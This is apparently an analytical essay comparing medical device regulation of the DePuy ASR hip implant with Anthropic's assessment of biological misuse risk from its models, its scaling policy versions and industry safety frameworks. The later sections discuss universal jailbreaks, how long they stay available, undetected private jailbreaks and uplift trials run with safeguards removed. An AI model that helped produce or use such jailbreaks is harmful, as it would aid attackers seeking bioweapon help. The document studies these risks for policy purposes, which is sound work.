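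The earlier hips had reached the market by comparison with still earlier ones. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces this chain back through 95 devices and more than five decades. It ended with three metal hips from before 1976, according to *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), a report from RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. Manufacturers had long since discontinued all three because they failed too often. The ASR XL also had a combination of features that no single earlier hip had.

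Clearance therefore meant only that the ASR XL seemed no worse than its predecessors, some of which were bad. The FDA could not reject a comparison merely because a manufacturer had voluntarily withdrawn the older device. Small differences can also add up along a chain of comparisons, as they can when an AI developer compares each model only with the previous one.

Patients who needed a new hip had much better alternatives than patients who received the Sapien heart valve. Graves reports that 95% of Australians who had a hip replaced still had a working joint ten years later. An untested design could therefore be much worse than existing implants but only slightly better.

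A clinical trial of the ASR XL might not have revealed the fault. The British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), told Cohen that trials before approval may be too small and too short. Suppose 5% of patients with a new hip design need another operation within two years, compared with 2% of those with an established one. In a trial with 200 patients in each group, about ten patients with the new design would need another operation, compared with four in the other group, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 1,000 in each group, the numbers would be about 50 and 20, which would be convincing. But even a modest trial can catch some problems, as the American study of the resurfacing version did when it found too many fractures.

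### Three years from warning to recall

A revision is an operation to replace all or part of a failed implant. About 1% of artificial hips normally need a revision each year. In 2007, the Australian registry reported that 5.16% of resurfacing ASRs had needed one within two years.

The dates below come mainly from the Parliament of Australia's *High revision rates*, part of a Senate committee's inquiry, and from an alert by the MHRA (2010).

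| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003 | DePuy begins selling the ASR in Europe and Australia |
| 2006 | The Australian registry publishes concerns about the resurfacing version, but the difference is not statistically significant |
| September 2007 | The registry tells Australia's regulator that the resurfacing version is failing at more than twice the normal rate |
| September 2008 | The registry reports that the ASR XL is also failing too often |
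| December 2009 | DePuy withdraws both versions in Australia |
| March 2010 | DePuy issues a safety notice |
| May 2010 | The MHRA advises surgeons on following up patients and positioning the implant |
| 24 August 2010 | DePuy recalls both versions worldwide |

The recall came almost three years after the first statistically significant warning and about four years after the first published concern.

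DePuy Orthopaedics (2010) cited unpublished data from the registry for England and Wales in its recall announcement. About 12% of patients with the resurfacing version and 13% of those with the ASR XL had needed a revision within five years. *Five-year results of the ASR XL Acetabular System* (2011) gives somewhat lower Australian figures: 10.9% for the resurfacing version, against 4.0% for other resurfacing hips, and 9.3% for the ASR XL, against 3.4% for other conventional hips. If the British rates applied to all 93,000 patients, between 11,000 and 12,000 would need another operation within five years. At the Australian rates for other hips, between 3,000 and 4,000 would.

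Graves counts the registry's early warning as a success, and Australia was the first country where DePuy stopped selling the ASR, but this happened 27 months after the warning. The Australian regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), first agreed to a plan to train surgeons in fitting the implant. According to the Parliament of Australia, the TGA took about nine months to review the registry's 2007 data. Its expert group then did not meet for almost 18 months, even though the registry also reported the ASR XL during that time. One patient who gave evidence to the inquiry had received a resurfacing ASR in November 2008, 14 months after the registry's warning.

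The TGA had some reason to hesitate, because a high revision rate doesn't prove that an implant is defective. The operation may be unusually difficult, or surgeons may choose the implant for patients who would do badly with any hip. By 2011 the registry had flagged 76 hip and knee implants, and only 15 had left the market after review. Still, the TGA could have asked DePuy to suspend sales while it investigated. Patients would have lost little, since surgeons could choose from many hips with better records.

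### Why voluntary reports missed the fault

Regulators also collect reports of individual failures, but they receive one only if somebody notices the harm, suspects the implant and reports it. With the ASR, this often did not happen. One patient told the Senate inquiry that a surgeon had blamed pain in the thigh and groin on the lower back. Another had consulted many doctors over 15 months before learning of a possible cause from a television programme. A British surgeon told Cohen that some colleagues with ties to DePuy had stopped using the hip without reporting its problems.

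The Australian registry can detect a problem with an implant that nobody already suspects. Hospitals fill in a form for almost every hip replacement, recording the patient, the side of the body and the exact model. They fill in another when a surgeon revises the hip, and the registry matches the two forms. It also checks its records against those of state health departments to find missing operations. When a model's revision rate is at least twice that of comparable implants, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, a panel of independent surgeons reviews the evidence. The Senate committee thought this threshold looked somewhat arbitrary, but the registry applies it to every manufacturer.

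The registry's main advantage is that it records how many implants are in use, which statisticians call the denominator. To see why this number matters, suppose that a regulator receives 40 reports of failure for each of two hip implant models, and that all the patients have had their implants for two years.

| | Hip A | Hip B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported failures | 40 | 40 |
| Implants in use | 1,000 | 10,000 |
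| Reported failure rate | 4% | 0.4% |
| Failures expected at 1% a year | 20 | 200 |

Judged by the number of reports alone, the hips look equally safe. Dividing by the number of implants in use shows that hip A has failed at least twice as often as expected. Hip B appears to fail a fifth as often as a normal hip, but surgeons may report few of its failures. If they report only one in ten, its true failure rate is 4%. A regulator therefore needs to know both how many implants are in use and what share of failures surgeons report. A registry that records almost every operation provides both figures.

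The Australian figures suggest that companies' reports were far from complete. The TGA received only 69 reports about the ASR from Johnson & Johnson before the withdrawal in December 2009, even though every early revision was reportable. The registry had recorded 5,573 ASR implants by then, so the reports alone would suggest an unremarkable failure rate of 1.2%. If 5% of the implants had needed revision, the company would have reported only a quarter of about 280 cases.

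Over the next 15 months Johnson & Johnson sent 332 more reports. More implants were failing as they aged, but publicity and the company's offer to pay for treatment probably also led to reports of older failures. Reports can therefore rise because people have started to look for a problem, even if the problem has not grown.

### When the manufacturer investigates

DePuy had to determine whether its product or the surgeons' technique was at fault, and it had a financial interest in the answer. In an internal email that Cohen obtained, DePuy blamed one surgeon's complications entirely on his technique, although he was experienced in resurfacing. In 2007, a DePuy engineer presented data showing markedly raised levels of metal in the blood of 30% of women and 7.5% of men with the implant. The engineer still blamed technique, even though the hip's designers had performed these operations and should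 have known best how to position it.

Graves told Cohen that, in the registry's data, surgeons who had fitted many ASRs had the same failure rates as those who had fitted few, which is strong evidence against inexperience as the cause. He also said that the registry had warned DePuy and the TGA 17 times between 2007 and 2009. Meanwhile DePuy told its sales staff to keep promoting the hip and circulated a paper by one of its designers that disputed the Australian figures. That designer received just over $500,000 in royalties in 2009–10, and another received almost $3 million. Royalties gave the people who knew the implant best a reason to defend it, though such payments are legal and don't prove bad faith.

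DePuy told Cohen that it had recalled the hip at the appropriate time, given the information available. It said the ASR's revision rate had seemed similar to that of other large metal-on-metal hips. This comparison set a low standard, because surgeons were also finding high failure rates in several of those hips.

The company also described its earlier decision to phase out the ASR as a commercial one. According to Ardaugh and colleagues, it gave "declining demand" as a reason for the Australian withdrawal. Demand probably had declined, because Australian surgeons had read the registry's reports. But a commercial explanation gives surgeons in other countries no reason to stop using an implant.

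British authorities relied heavily on the manufacturer. The MHRA told Cohen that monitoring a device was the manufacturer's responsibility, and it refused to release reports of ASR failures because the law kept them confidential. In the spring of 2010, two researchers from a hospital in north-east England asked the agency to ban the ASR. They told Cohen that officials had said they would be sued, though the MHRA denied that the threat of legal action would ever influence it.

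Regulators gained better access to independent evidence in 2010, when the Australian registry gave the TGA and the FDA direct access to its data. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012), the FDA ordered manufacturers of metal-on-metal hips in May 2011 to study how their products performed after sale. The Senate committee saw merit in requiring at least two years of clinical evidence before approval. It also praised a US law that makes manufacturers disclose payments to doctors. Disclosure can help patients question a surgeon's advice, but manufacturers still investigate their own products.

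### What European law now requires

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, formally *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), gives manufacturers detailed duties after a device goes on sale. They must first write a surveillance plan that states what information they will collect and what results would lead them to reconsider the balance of benefits and risks.

For implants such as hips, the manufacturer must also update a safety report every year. The report includes the number of devices sold and an estimate of how many people use them, which are needed to calculate how often problems occur. A certifier such as BSI reviews the report and makes its evaluation available to national authorities.

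Under the regulation, a manufacturer normally has 15 days after learning of a serious incident to report it to those authorities. It has ten days if a patient has died or unexpectedly suffered a serious decline in health, and two days if the incident is a serious threat to public health. A manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident qualifies must report it anyway.

Manufacturers don't have to report each expected side effect separately if they have already documented and quantified it. Instead, the regulation requires them to report a statistically significant increase in these effects that could change the balance of benefits and risks. This suits problems like hip revisions, which occur with every model, because a doubling of the revision rate is much stronger evidence of a problem with the implant than a single revision is.

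Manufacturers must also tell the authorities about safety measures such as recalls, including those taken outside the EU if the reason also applies to devices sold inside it. Under this rule, DePuy would have had to report the Australian withdrawal in Europe, unless it could maintain that the reason was purely commercial. National authorities monitor a manufacturer's investigation of a serious incident and can start their own. The manufacturer must use everything it learns to update its benefit-risk determination.

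American rules are broadly similar. Manufacturers must normally report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA within 30 days. The FDA can also order a study of a device already on sale, such as one meant to stay in the body for more than a year.

These duties would probably have produced more and earlier reports about the ASR. They might not have brought the recall forward by much, because DePuy and the TGA already had the registry's evidence in September 2007 and disagreed with the registry about what it meant. European law doesn't set a failure rate at which a hip implant must be withdrawn, so a manufacturer and a regulator can still spend years discussing the same figures.

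In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying these rules, partly by ending the fixed five-year cycle for renewing certificates, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. The European Parliament is due to vote on the proposal in December 2026, as Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports. Without scheduled renewals, certifiers would depend more on evidence that manufacturers collect after sale.

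### The harm that the registry could not count

The registry detected the ASR's failures because they were common, a revision is hard to miss, and the hospital's records identify the implant. Even the registry could have missed a defect that killed one patient in 10,000, just as the Sapien's trial could have missed a rare defect.

The warning was useful because surgeons could act on it by choosing another hip. The registry later found high revision rates in other metal-on-metal hips with large heads. In the year after it published those results in 2010, Australian surgeons used 86% fewer of these hips than at the peak in 2009. But patients who already had an ASR had to either keep an implant that might be damaging the tissue around it or have an operation that was riskier and more likely to fail than the first.

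Metal poisoning was much harder to detect. Patients described failing eyesight, ringing in the ears and heart palpitations, all of which have many other causes, and no hospital form linked these symptoms to a hip implant. Similarly, a police record of a cyberattack may not show which AI model the attacker used. In 2011 Graves told the Senate inquiry that medical journals had described only four cases worldwide of body-wide cobalt poisoning from hip implants. A TGA official told the inquiry that nobody knew how many people with such implants had high cobalt levels but no symptoms. After eight years and 93,000 implants, doctors could estimate how many ASR hips had failed but not how many patients the metal had poisoned.

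## Anthropic's judgement of biological misuse risk

DePuy and its regulators could argue about failure rates because hospitals had recorded thousands of hip operations. Anthropic had no such record when it judged the risk that someone would use its models to make a biological weapon. Terrorists have rarely used such weapons, and their attacks have caused few casualties, but a disease that spreads from person to person could kill millions. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), the company concluded that its models' contribution to this risk was "very low but not negligible". It also published much of its reasoning, so outsiders can follow the decision.

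### A precaution in May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Under the policy then in force, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". It grouped those measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covers basic protections such as refusal training and usage rules. ASL-3 adds real-time classifiers, a continuing search for jailbreaks, and stronger security against theft of the model.

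Opus 4 did so well in biology tests that Anthropic was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for the stronger ASL-3 safeguards. It applied them without having shown that the model was dangerous. HSE took a similar precaution with genetically modified organisms. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, stayed at ASL-2. Anthropic has since required ASL-3 for every model with general abilities similar to or greater than Opus 4's.

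### The two-day trial

Anthropic gave participants two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon, to test how much Claude helped them. The control group could use the internet but not Claude, while the other participants had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

| | Controls | With Claude Sonnet 4 | With Claude Opus 4 |
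|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the plan | 25% | 42% ± 11% | 63% ± 13% |
| Uplift over controls | – | 1.70 times | 2.53 times |

Anthropic had set an uplift of 2.8 times as its threshold for ASL-3, equivalent to a score of about 70%. Opus 4's result was below that, but its margin of error extended to 76%, so the trial could not show that the model was safely below the threshold.

An uplift of 2.53 in plan scores can't simply be converted into an increase in the risk of an attack. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, so perhaps none of them would have worked. The true effect could also be much larger than the ratio. Suppose that a project has ten essential steps and that the scores are the chances of getting each step right. Someone with a 25% chance at each step would complete all ten about once in a million attempts, and someone with a 63% chance would do so about once in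 100, making the second person roughly 10,000 times as likely to succeed. Real steps are not independent or equally difficult, so these figures are only illustrative.

Deloitte staff with experience in biosecurity also questioned Opus 4 for three days, with and without its safeguards. They found that it substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but they also found critical errors that would stop many people from succeeding.

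Neither exercise used Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model when the company judged the risk. Anthropic reserves these expensive trials for weaker models, where the result decides between ASL-2 and ASL-3, and applies ASL-3 to stronger models without a trial. This is a sensible way to choose safeguards, but it is less useful for estimating residual risk, because the harm if a safeguard fails depends on what the model can do. Automated tests suggest that the newer models can do more. On two sets of long virology tasks, the best scores from Anthropic's newer models were 0.89 and 0.91, above the ASL-3 threshold of 0.8. On virology questions with images, Opus 4.6 scored 48%, compared with 22% for human experts.

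Anthropic concedes that it is hard to estimate from these test results how much help a real attacker would receive over a project lasting months. It doesn't know how skilled attackers are, and experts disagree about how far laboratory work depends on practical skills that can't be learned from text. The tests also use substitutes for the dangerous tasks. The true risk could therefore be higher or lower than the scores suggest.

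### Why lasting jailbreaks matter most

Because Anthropic could not rule out that its stronger models were dangerous, its case for a low residual risk depends mainly on the safeguards. Anthropic expects that making a biological weapon would take months, and that someone without expert training would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or longer. A jailbreak that works once, or that makes the model's answers much worse, would be of limited use to such a person. The main danger is a universal jailbreak (one that gets past the safeguards across a whole field of harmful questions) that keeps working and leaves the model's abilities intact.

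The assumption about time is plausible but untested. An attacker might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help, and Anthropic says it has no confident view on whether that would work. If it did, Anthropic's safeguards would still block many requests, but the company would have less confidence in them.

In 2025 Anthropic expected that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or about 37 to 73 days a year. The figure depends on how often people find jailbreaks and how long the company takes to fix them. If four appeared each year without overlapping and each lasted ten days, they would be available for 40 days, or about one day in nine. If each lasted 30 days, the total would be 120 days, or about one day in three. Slow fixes would also give an attacker longer unbroken periods of help,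 which matter most if the project takes months.

By February 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak against its new classifiers that had become public since their launch in May 2025. It had found some privately, through outside testers and a programme that pays hackers up to $45,000 for each new one. An average of more than 100 hackers a month had taken part. Most of the jailbreaks they found seemed to weaken the model's answers, and the company had fixed all but the latest. The fixes took longer than it had hoped, but it does not say how long. If a jailbreak of this kind became public, the original estimate of one day in five to ten might be too low.

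Anthropic also pays contractors to look for jailbreaks on hidden parts of the internet. They had found none, though the company acknowledges that the contractors may not have reached the places where people trade jailbreaks. Anthropic had earlier described checking past conversations with slower classifiers as a possible way to spot jailbreaks in use, but it had since given this less priority because the results were not useful enough to act on. Without such checks, a jailbreak that its discoverer keeps secret is harder to detect, just as some hip failures stayed hidden because surgeons did not report them.

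An attacker might also get the same help by finding or buying a secret jailbreak, stealing the model, or asking questions that seem innocent. Anthropic considers each of these less likely than the use of a public jailbreak. It withheld one further route from the published version for safety reasons. Outsiders can't check the whole argument as a result, but publishing every weakness would help attackers.

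### Users without the filters

Some biologists can't do their work if a classifier blocks their questions, so Anthropic exempts certain users after vetting them by hand. One large life sciences company may have up to 10,000 exemptions. Authorised users with security clearances can use a version of Claude for the US government that runs on isolated networks without the classifiers. Anthropic sets no limit on the number of these users beyond its computing capacity, and millions of Americans hold such clearances. Other exemptions covered a few hundred people.

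Even a small chance of misuse can matter in a group this large. If one exempt user in 20,000 (an invented rate) wanted to cause harm or let an attacker take over their account, a group of 10,000 would have about a 39% chance of including at least one such user. Most people who misused their access would still fail to make a weapon. Anthropic also monitors how trusted customers use the model and searches for leaked credentials. In November 2025 it began granting exemptions at large organisations only to employees who could show they needed one, instead of to everyone there. It expects to grant more exemptions over time.

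The exemptions trade some safety for usefulness, as the FDA's approval of the Sapien did. The FDA had trial results to weigh, but Anthropic has published no estimate of how much research the exemptions make possible or how much risk they add.

Anthropic was more explicit about a trade-off over new biological weapons designed to be worse than any known disease. It judged the risk from these weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty, because Opus 4.6 did not seem capable enough to help. In one trial, experts with doctorates tried to plan the reconstruction of a difficult virus. Their plans contained an average of 5.6 critical failures, above the minimum of 1.8 that Anthropic required to rule out the higher level of danger. Anthropic had not extended its strongest filters to every use that might contribute to such a weapon, because that could obstruct valuable medical research. It was not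 sure that any way of making this risk very low would do society more good than harm.

### What "very low" means

For known biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic concluded that its models would not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It recommends the same standard for the whole industry. Anthropic calls the risk "very low but not negligible" but gives no yearly probability of an attack or number of deaths. A chance of one in 1,000 a year and a chance of one in a million could both be called very low, yet in Britain the difference could decide whether HSE tolerated a major industrial site. To show how severe an attack could be, Anthropic cites the trillions of dollars that the COVID-19 pandemic cost.

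Leaving out a number is reasonable, because nobody knows how many people want to make such a weapon, and a precise figure might suggest more knowledge than Anthropic has. But a verbal description of the risk is difficult to test against later events. If next year's model doubled the risk, Anthropic could still call it "very low", and no outsider could show that the risk had crossed a limit.

### The benefits on the other side

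Anthropic's policy requires the company to explain whether the benefits justify a risk. Anthropic decided that its work so far passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because it keeps the company able to do several potentially beneficial things. Most of these depend on Anthropic remaining among the leading AI developers.

Anthropic says it gives non-profit organisations discounts of 70% to 75% and builds tools for science. It says more than 10,000 scientists had used its connections to research literature and similar tools in the previous 28 days. It also says it develops safety methods and tries to make them cheap enough for other companies to copy. It publishes research on AI's dangers and advises governments, and it thinks governments listen partly because its models are among the best.

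Anthropic deliberately counts only the benefits it adds beyond those the rest of the industry provides. This is stricter than counting everything people do with Claude, since many could use a competitor's model instead. But the discounts and the number of scientists measure activity, not lives saved or diseases cured, and no figure measures the value of the company's influence. Anthropic also does not compare releasing Opus 4.6 with releasing it later or to fewer people. It could claim the same benefits for almost any release that helped it stay at the frontier.

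A medical regulator would find this judgement hard to use. The Sapien's benefits came from the valve itself, and the patients who risked a stroke were the ones who stood to gain. The main benefits in Anthropic's case come from the company's continued success, which also benefits its owners and staff, while the people at risk from a biological attack could be anywhere. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes the related complaint that Amodei's November essay asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

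Anthropic acknowledges a harm that the benefits might not outweigh. By building powerful models, it may help competitors build similar ones sooner, perhaps with weaker safeguards. Others can learn from its models or copy them, and its commercial success attracts investment to the field. The company says it isn't obvious whether faster progress raises or lowers the overall risk. Faster progress could leave less time to prepare, for example, but it could also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. Anthropic treats this as a caveat to its verdict, and says the verdict may have to rely more on the benefits section if its models become riskier.

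### One company's share of the risk

Anthropic reached the same verdict on marginal and absolute risk. It defines marginal risk as the risk its own models add to that from other developers' models. It uses "absolute risk" unusually, to mean the risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

The difference between marginal and absolute risk matters when several companies sell similar products. Suppose five developers offer equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, and an attacker could use any of them. Withdrawing one model would barely reduce the risk, because the attacker would use another. Each company could truthfully say that its marginal risk was close to zero, although together the five had created all of the risk. Anthropic's absolute measure avoids this problem because it covers the risk that would result if every developer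 behaved the same way.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, sets out when the company may rely on marginal risk. If Anthropic finds that models like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry, it may still go ahead partly because competitors' models pose similar dangers. It must then explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, how the comparison affected the decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

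Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to proceed, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in governing the company. If marginal risk plays a major part in the decision, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the assessment. The February verdict did not require this approval because Anthropic considered the absolute risk of biological misuse very low as well.

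Requiring two more approvals makes it harder for executives to excuse a dangerous release by pointing to competitors. But the requirement applies only if the executives first judge the absolute risk to be high, and the policy sets no numerical threshold between high and low risk.

### The dispute over version 3

Earlier versions of the policy left less room for such comparisons. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3 separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone.

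Anthropic says it made the change because of a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped while others continued with weaker safeguards, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful developer would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. The company acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but says it is likely enough to prepare for.

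The argument has a real basis, since withdrawing one product can leave similar ones on sale, as happened with Opana ER. A single company has even less power than a regulator, which can make the same rule for every manufacturer.

Yet every developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will pause. A promise to pause matters most when competitors are pressing ahead, which is when version 3 allows Anthropic to continue. The argument also holds only if competitors can offer a similarly dangerous model. That may not be true for the leading company, whose new model could give attackers something they can't get elsewhere. And since competitors' models keep improving, a comparison with them can hide a rise in total risk, as Ziosi and colleagues warned.

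Anthropic's policy answers part of this objection. If the company has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. However, it defines "highly capable" by a model's ability to automate AI research, so a model that was far ahead only in its usefulness for biological weapons would not trigger the promise.

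Version 3 also keeps a firmer commitment on known biological weapons than the general argument suggests. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections whatever other companies do. It may change the details, but any replacements must be at least as robust. It expects to keep meeting its own industry standard, though it offers no guarantee because attackers adapt. The loss of the promise to pause therefore matters most for future models that ASL-3 can't make safe enough.

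### The rules now in force

Anthropic had revised version 3 four times by July 2026. In April, after readers questioned the wording, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause when the policy did not require it to. Later that month it gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It keeps the rules on marginal risk and the requirement to publish a risk report every three to six months. The company must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. If it removes material from a public report, it must say so and show the complete version to at least 200 employees. Before July, all staff with ordinary clearance were supposed to see the complete version, but they now receive one with minimal redactions.

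An outside review is required only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers a "highly capable" model and its redactions would prevent a reader from judging the risk. A biological assessment can therefore go unreviewed even if outsiders can't follow it. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their disagreements, but the model can be released without their approval.

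Anthropic also changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in May. The old threshold covered models that could "significantly help" a well-supported team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new one covers models that can replace the scarce experts such a team would otherwise have to recruit, for weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model now has to do more to reach the threshold, but the harm can be smaller. Anthropic says the new wording better matches the danger that concerns it. Even if that is right, a developer that can rewrite its own threshold has much more freedom than a company subject to HSE's limits.

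### The pause in November

Anthropic used that freedom when it decided to pause general release of new frontier models. Amodei announced the pause on 30 November, along with a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. The release pause was about misuse, and CyberScoop quotes Amodei as saying it would last until the company could improve its classifiers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the training delay was instead meant to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment (how well its behaviour matches human intentions and values).

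The pause is evidence that a company will sometimes hold back a release without a binding promise to do so. Anthropic paused although its competitors had not, and Amodei described the delays as costly. According to Nolan, Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and began moving more than 100 others. Outside evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, now have access to its models similar to that of employees.

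But Amodei gave no measurable standard for the classifiers, so outsiders can't tell how far short they fell or when the pause should end. CyberScoop mentions concerns about hacking but not biology, so the pause may be weak evidence about the biological safeguards. Earlier in November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had made a broader criticism, declaring that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

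Anthropic writes that outside bodies, rather than developers, should ideally decide which companies must argue that their models are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. Such bodies would weaken the case for relying on marginal risk, because they could hold competitors to the same standard.

### Other developers' rules

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also rely on judgement. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before the release of a model that reaches "High" capability. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, but doesn't say what probability is acceptable. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, and the company's leaders decide.

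OpenAI also takes marginal risk into account. It may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but says it would first confirm that the risk had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as updated in September 2025, the company prepares a safety case before the general release of a model that reaches a "critical capability level" for misuse. An internal body decides whether the safety case is adequate.

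SaferAI, a French non-profit, compared the safety frameworks of 12 companies in late 2025, before Anthropic adopted version 3. It scored them against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 52%, so companies could improve considerably without new methods. One of the most common gaps was the lack of a numerical limit on acceptable risk.

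The scores measure what companies wrote down, not how well their safeguards work. A company could have excellent classifiers but a vague framework, or it could ignore a detailed framework. In choosing its criteria, SaferAI also assumes that AI developers should manage risk as older industries do, which is harder when nobody can estimate the likelihood of an attack.

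## An estimate of AI-enabled bioterrorism tested against British limits

Anthropic called the biological risk from its models "very low" without giving a number. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research institute GovAI, estimates that if future AI systems reached two defined levels of ability and nobody added safeguards, the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That is equivalent to 12,000 more expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. This increase looks either almost acceptable or thousands of times too high, depending on which British safety limit is used.

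### From a test result to a death toll

The estimate covers attacks in which one to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, make and release a contagious virus. An epidemic here means more than 10,000 deaths within three years. Righetti leaves out states, larger groups and weapons such as anthrax, so the total biological risk from the same AI systems would be higher.

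Each level of ability corresponds to an experiment. AI reaches the first level if, in a randomised trial, it enables an extra ten in every 100 science and engineering graduates to make a flu virus in a laboratory within three months. It reaches the second if expert judges rate the attack plans that graduates write with its help satisfactory (seven out of nine). In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet averaged 3.5.

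The model then multiplies six quantities: the number of people with enough education and money, the share who could make the virus, the share who would get past obstacles such as the police, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths. Righetti does this for about 150,000 people worldwide with laboratory biology doctorates, 20 million science and engineering graduates, and 200 million others. For the graduates, the yearly chance of an epidemic today is

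20 million × 1% × 26% × 0.03 per million × 20% = about 0.03%.

With the more capable AI, 11% of graduates could make the virus instead of 1%. The model also assumes that twice as many would try, because success would seem more likely. The result is

20 million × 11% × 26% × 0.06 per million × 20% = about 0.7%.

On these figures, people with biology doctorates account for about three-quarters of the risk today, and graduates would account for most of it once AI could coach them.

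The estimate bases its death toll on the history of natural pandemics, with an average of about 2.5 million and a likely range of 100,000 to 10 million. The headline figures for yearly deaths are medians from many simulations. Multiplying the added 0.85 percentage points by 2.5 million gives about 21,000 deaths instead of 12,000, because a few enormous epidemics pull the average up. A third ability, finding new viruses that could cause a pandemic, would raise the yearly total from 14,000 deaths to about 52,000.

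Righetti has good data on how many graduates there are and how deadly pandemics have been, but very little on how many people would try to start one. Known biological plots suggest about 0.01 attempts a year per million people, while the rate of assassination attempts on American presidents suggests about 0.1. Public records may also miss many plots. They list roughly one incident involving the poison ricin in the United States every three years, but some specialists believe there are more than ten a year.

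The final range is correspondingly wide, from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year with the more capable AI. Six experts and five "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, reviewed the model and made their own estimates. The medians rose from 2,000 deaths a year to 8,000. The reviewers had first read a draft containing the author's reasoning, so their broad agreement supports the estimate less than independent agreement would.

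### Two British limits, two verdicts

The deaths are worldwide, so 12,000 a year among 8 billion people would add 1.5 in a million to each person's annual risk. HSE treats a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable, so the increase would fall just inside the tolerable region. Even 305,000 deaths a year would mean a risk of 38 in a million, well under the limit of 100 in a million for a member of the public.

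The estimate does, however, exceed the limit on societal risk. An increase of 0.85 percentage points is an added chance of 1 in 118 a year of an epidemic killing more than 10,000 people. HSE's limit for an accident killing 50 or more at a major industrial site is 1 in 5,000 a year, so the estimate is 42 times the limit for a far smaller disaster. Extending the line in HSE's withdrawn guidance for chemical sites to 10,000 deaths would give a limit of 1 in a million a year, and the estimate is about 8,500 times that. If the death tolls follow the skewed curve that the model uses by default, about half of these epidemics would kill more than a million people. The added chance of one that large would be about 1 in 240 a year, compared with a limit of 1 in 100 million on the extended line.

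The results differ because only the individual test divides the deaths by the number of people at risk. For a plant with 10,000 neighbours, a one-in-a-million risk to each person a year adds up to 0.01 expected deaths a year, the same as an accident that kills 50 people once in 5,000 years. For the whole world, the same individual risk adds up to 8,000 expected deaths a year. A limit on individual risk that is quite strict for a plant therefore permits a great many deaths when it is applied to everyone on Earth.

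The societal limit is also hard to apply to AI, because HSE set it for one site and the estimate covers AI systems in general. Suppose that 10,000 factories each had a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing 10,000 people. Every factory would be on the extended line, yet together they would cause such a disaster about once a century, slightly more often than the AI estimate. Whether AI exceeds the limit slightly or by thousands of times therefore depends partly on whether we treat a model, a company or the whole industry as the "site". The risk from natural pandemics also already exceeds any such limit. In the instructions to reviewers, Righetti put the yearly chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 at about 1 in 100.

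Still, the societal test better reflects the fear that one bioterrorist could kill millions at once. A regulator would need a societal limit for AI, but could not simply copy the one from Canvey Island.

### What safeguards would be worth

Under the gross disproportion test, the choice between these verdicts changes how much developers must spend. With HSE's 2008 value for preventing a death, safeguards that removed all the added risk would be worth

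12,000 × £1.65 million = £19.8 billion a year.

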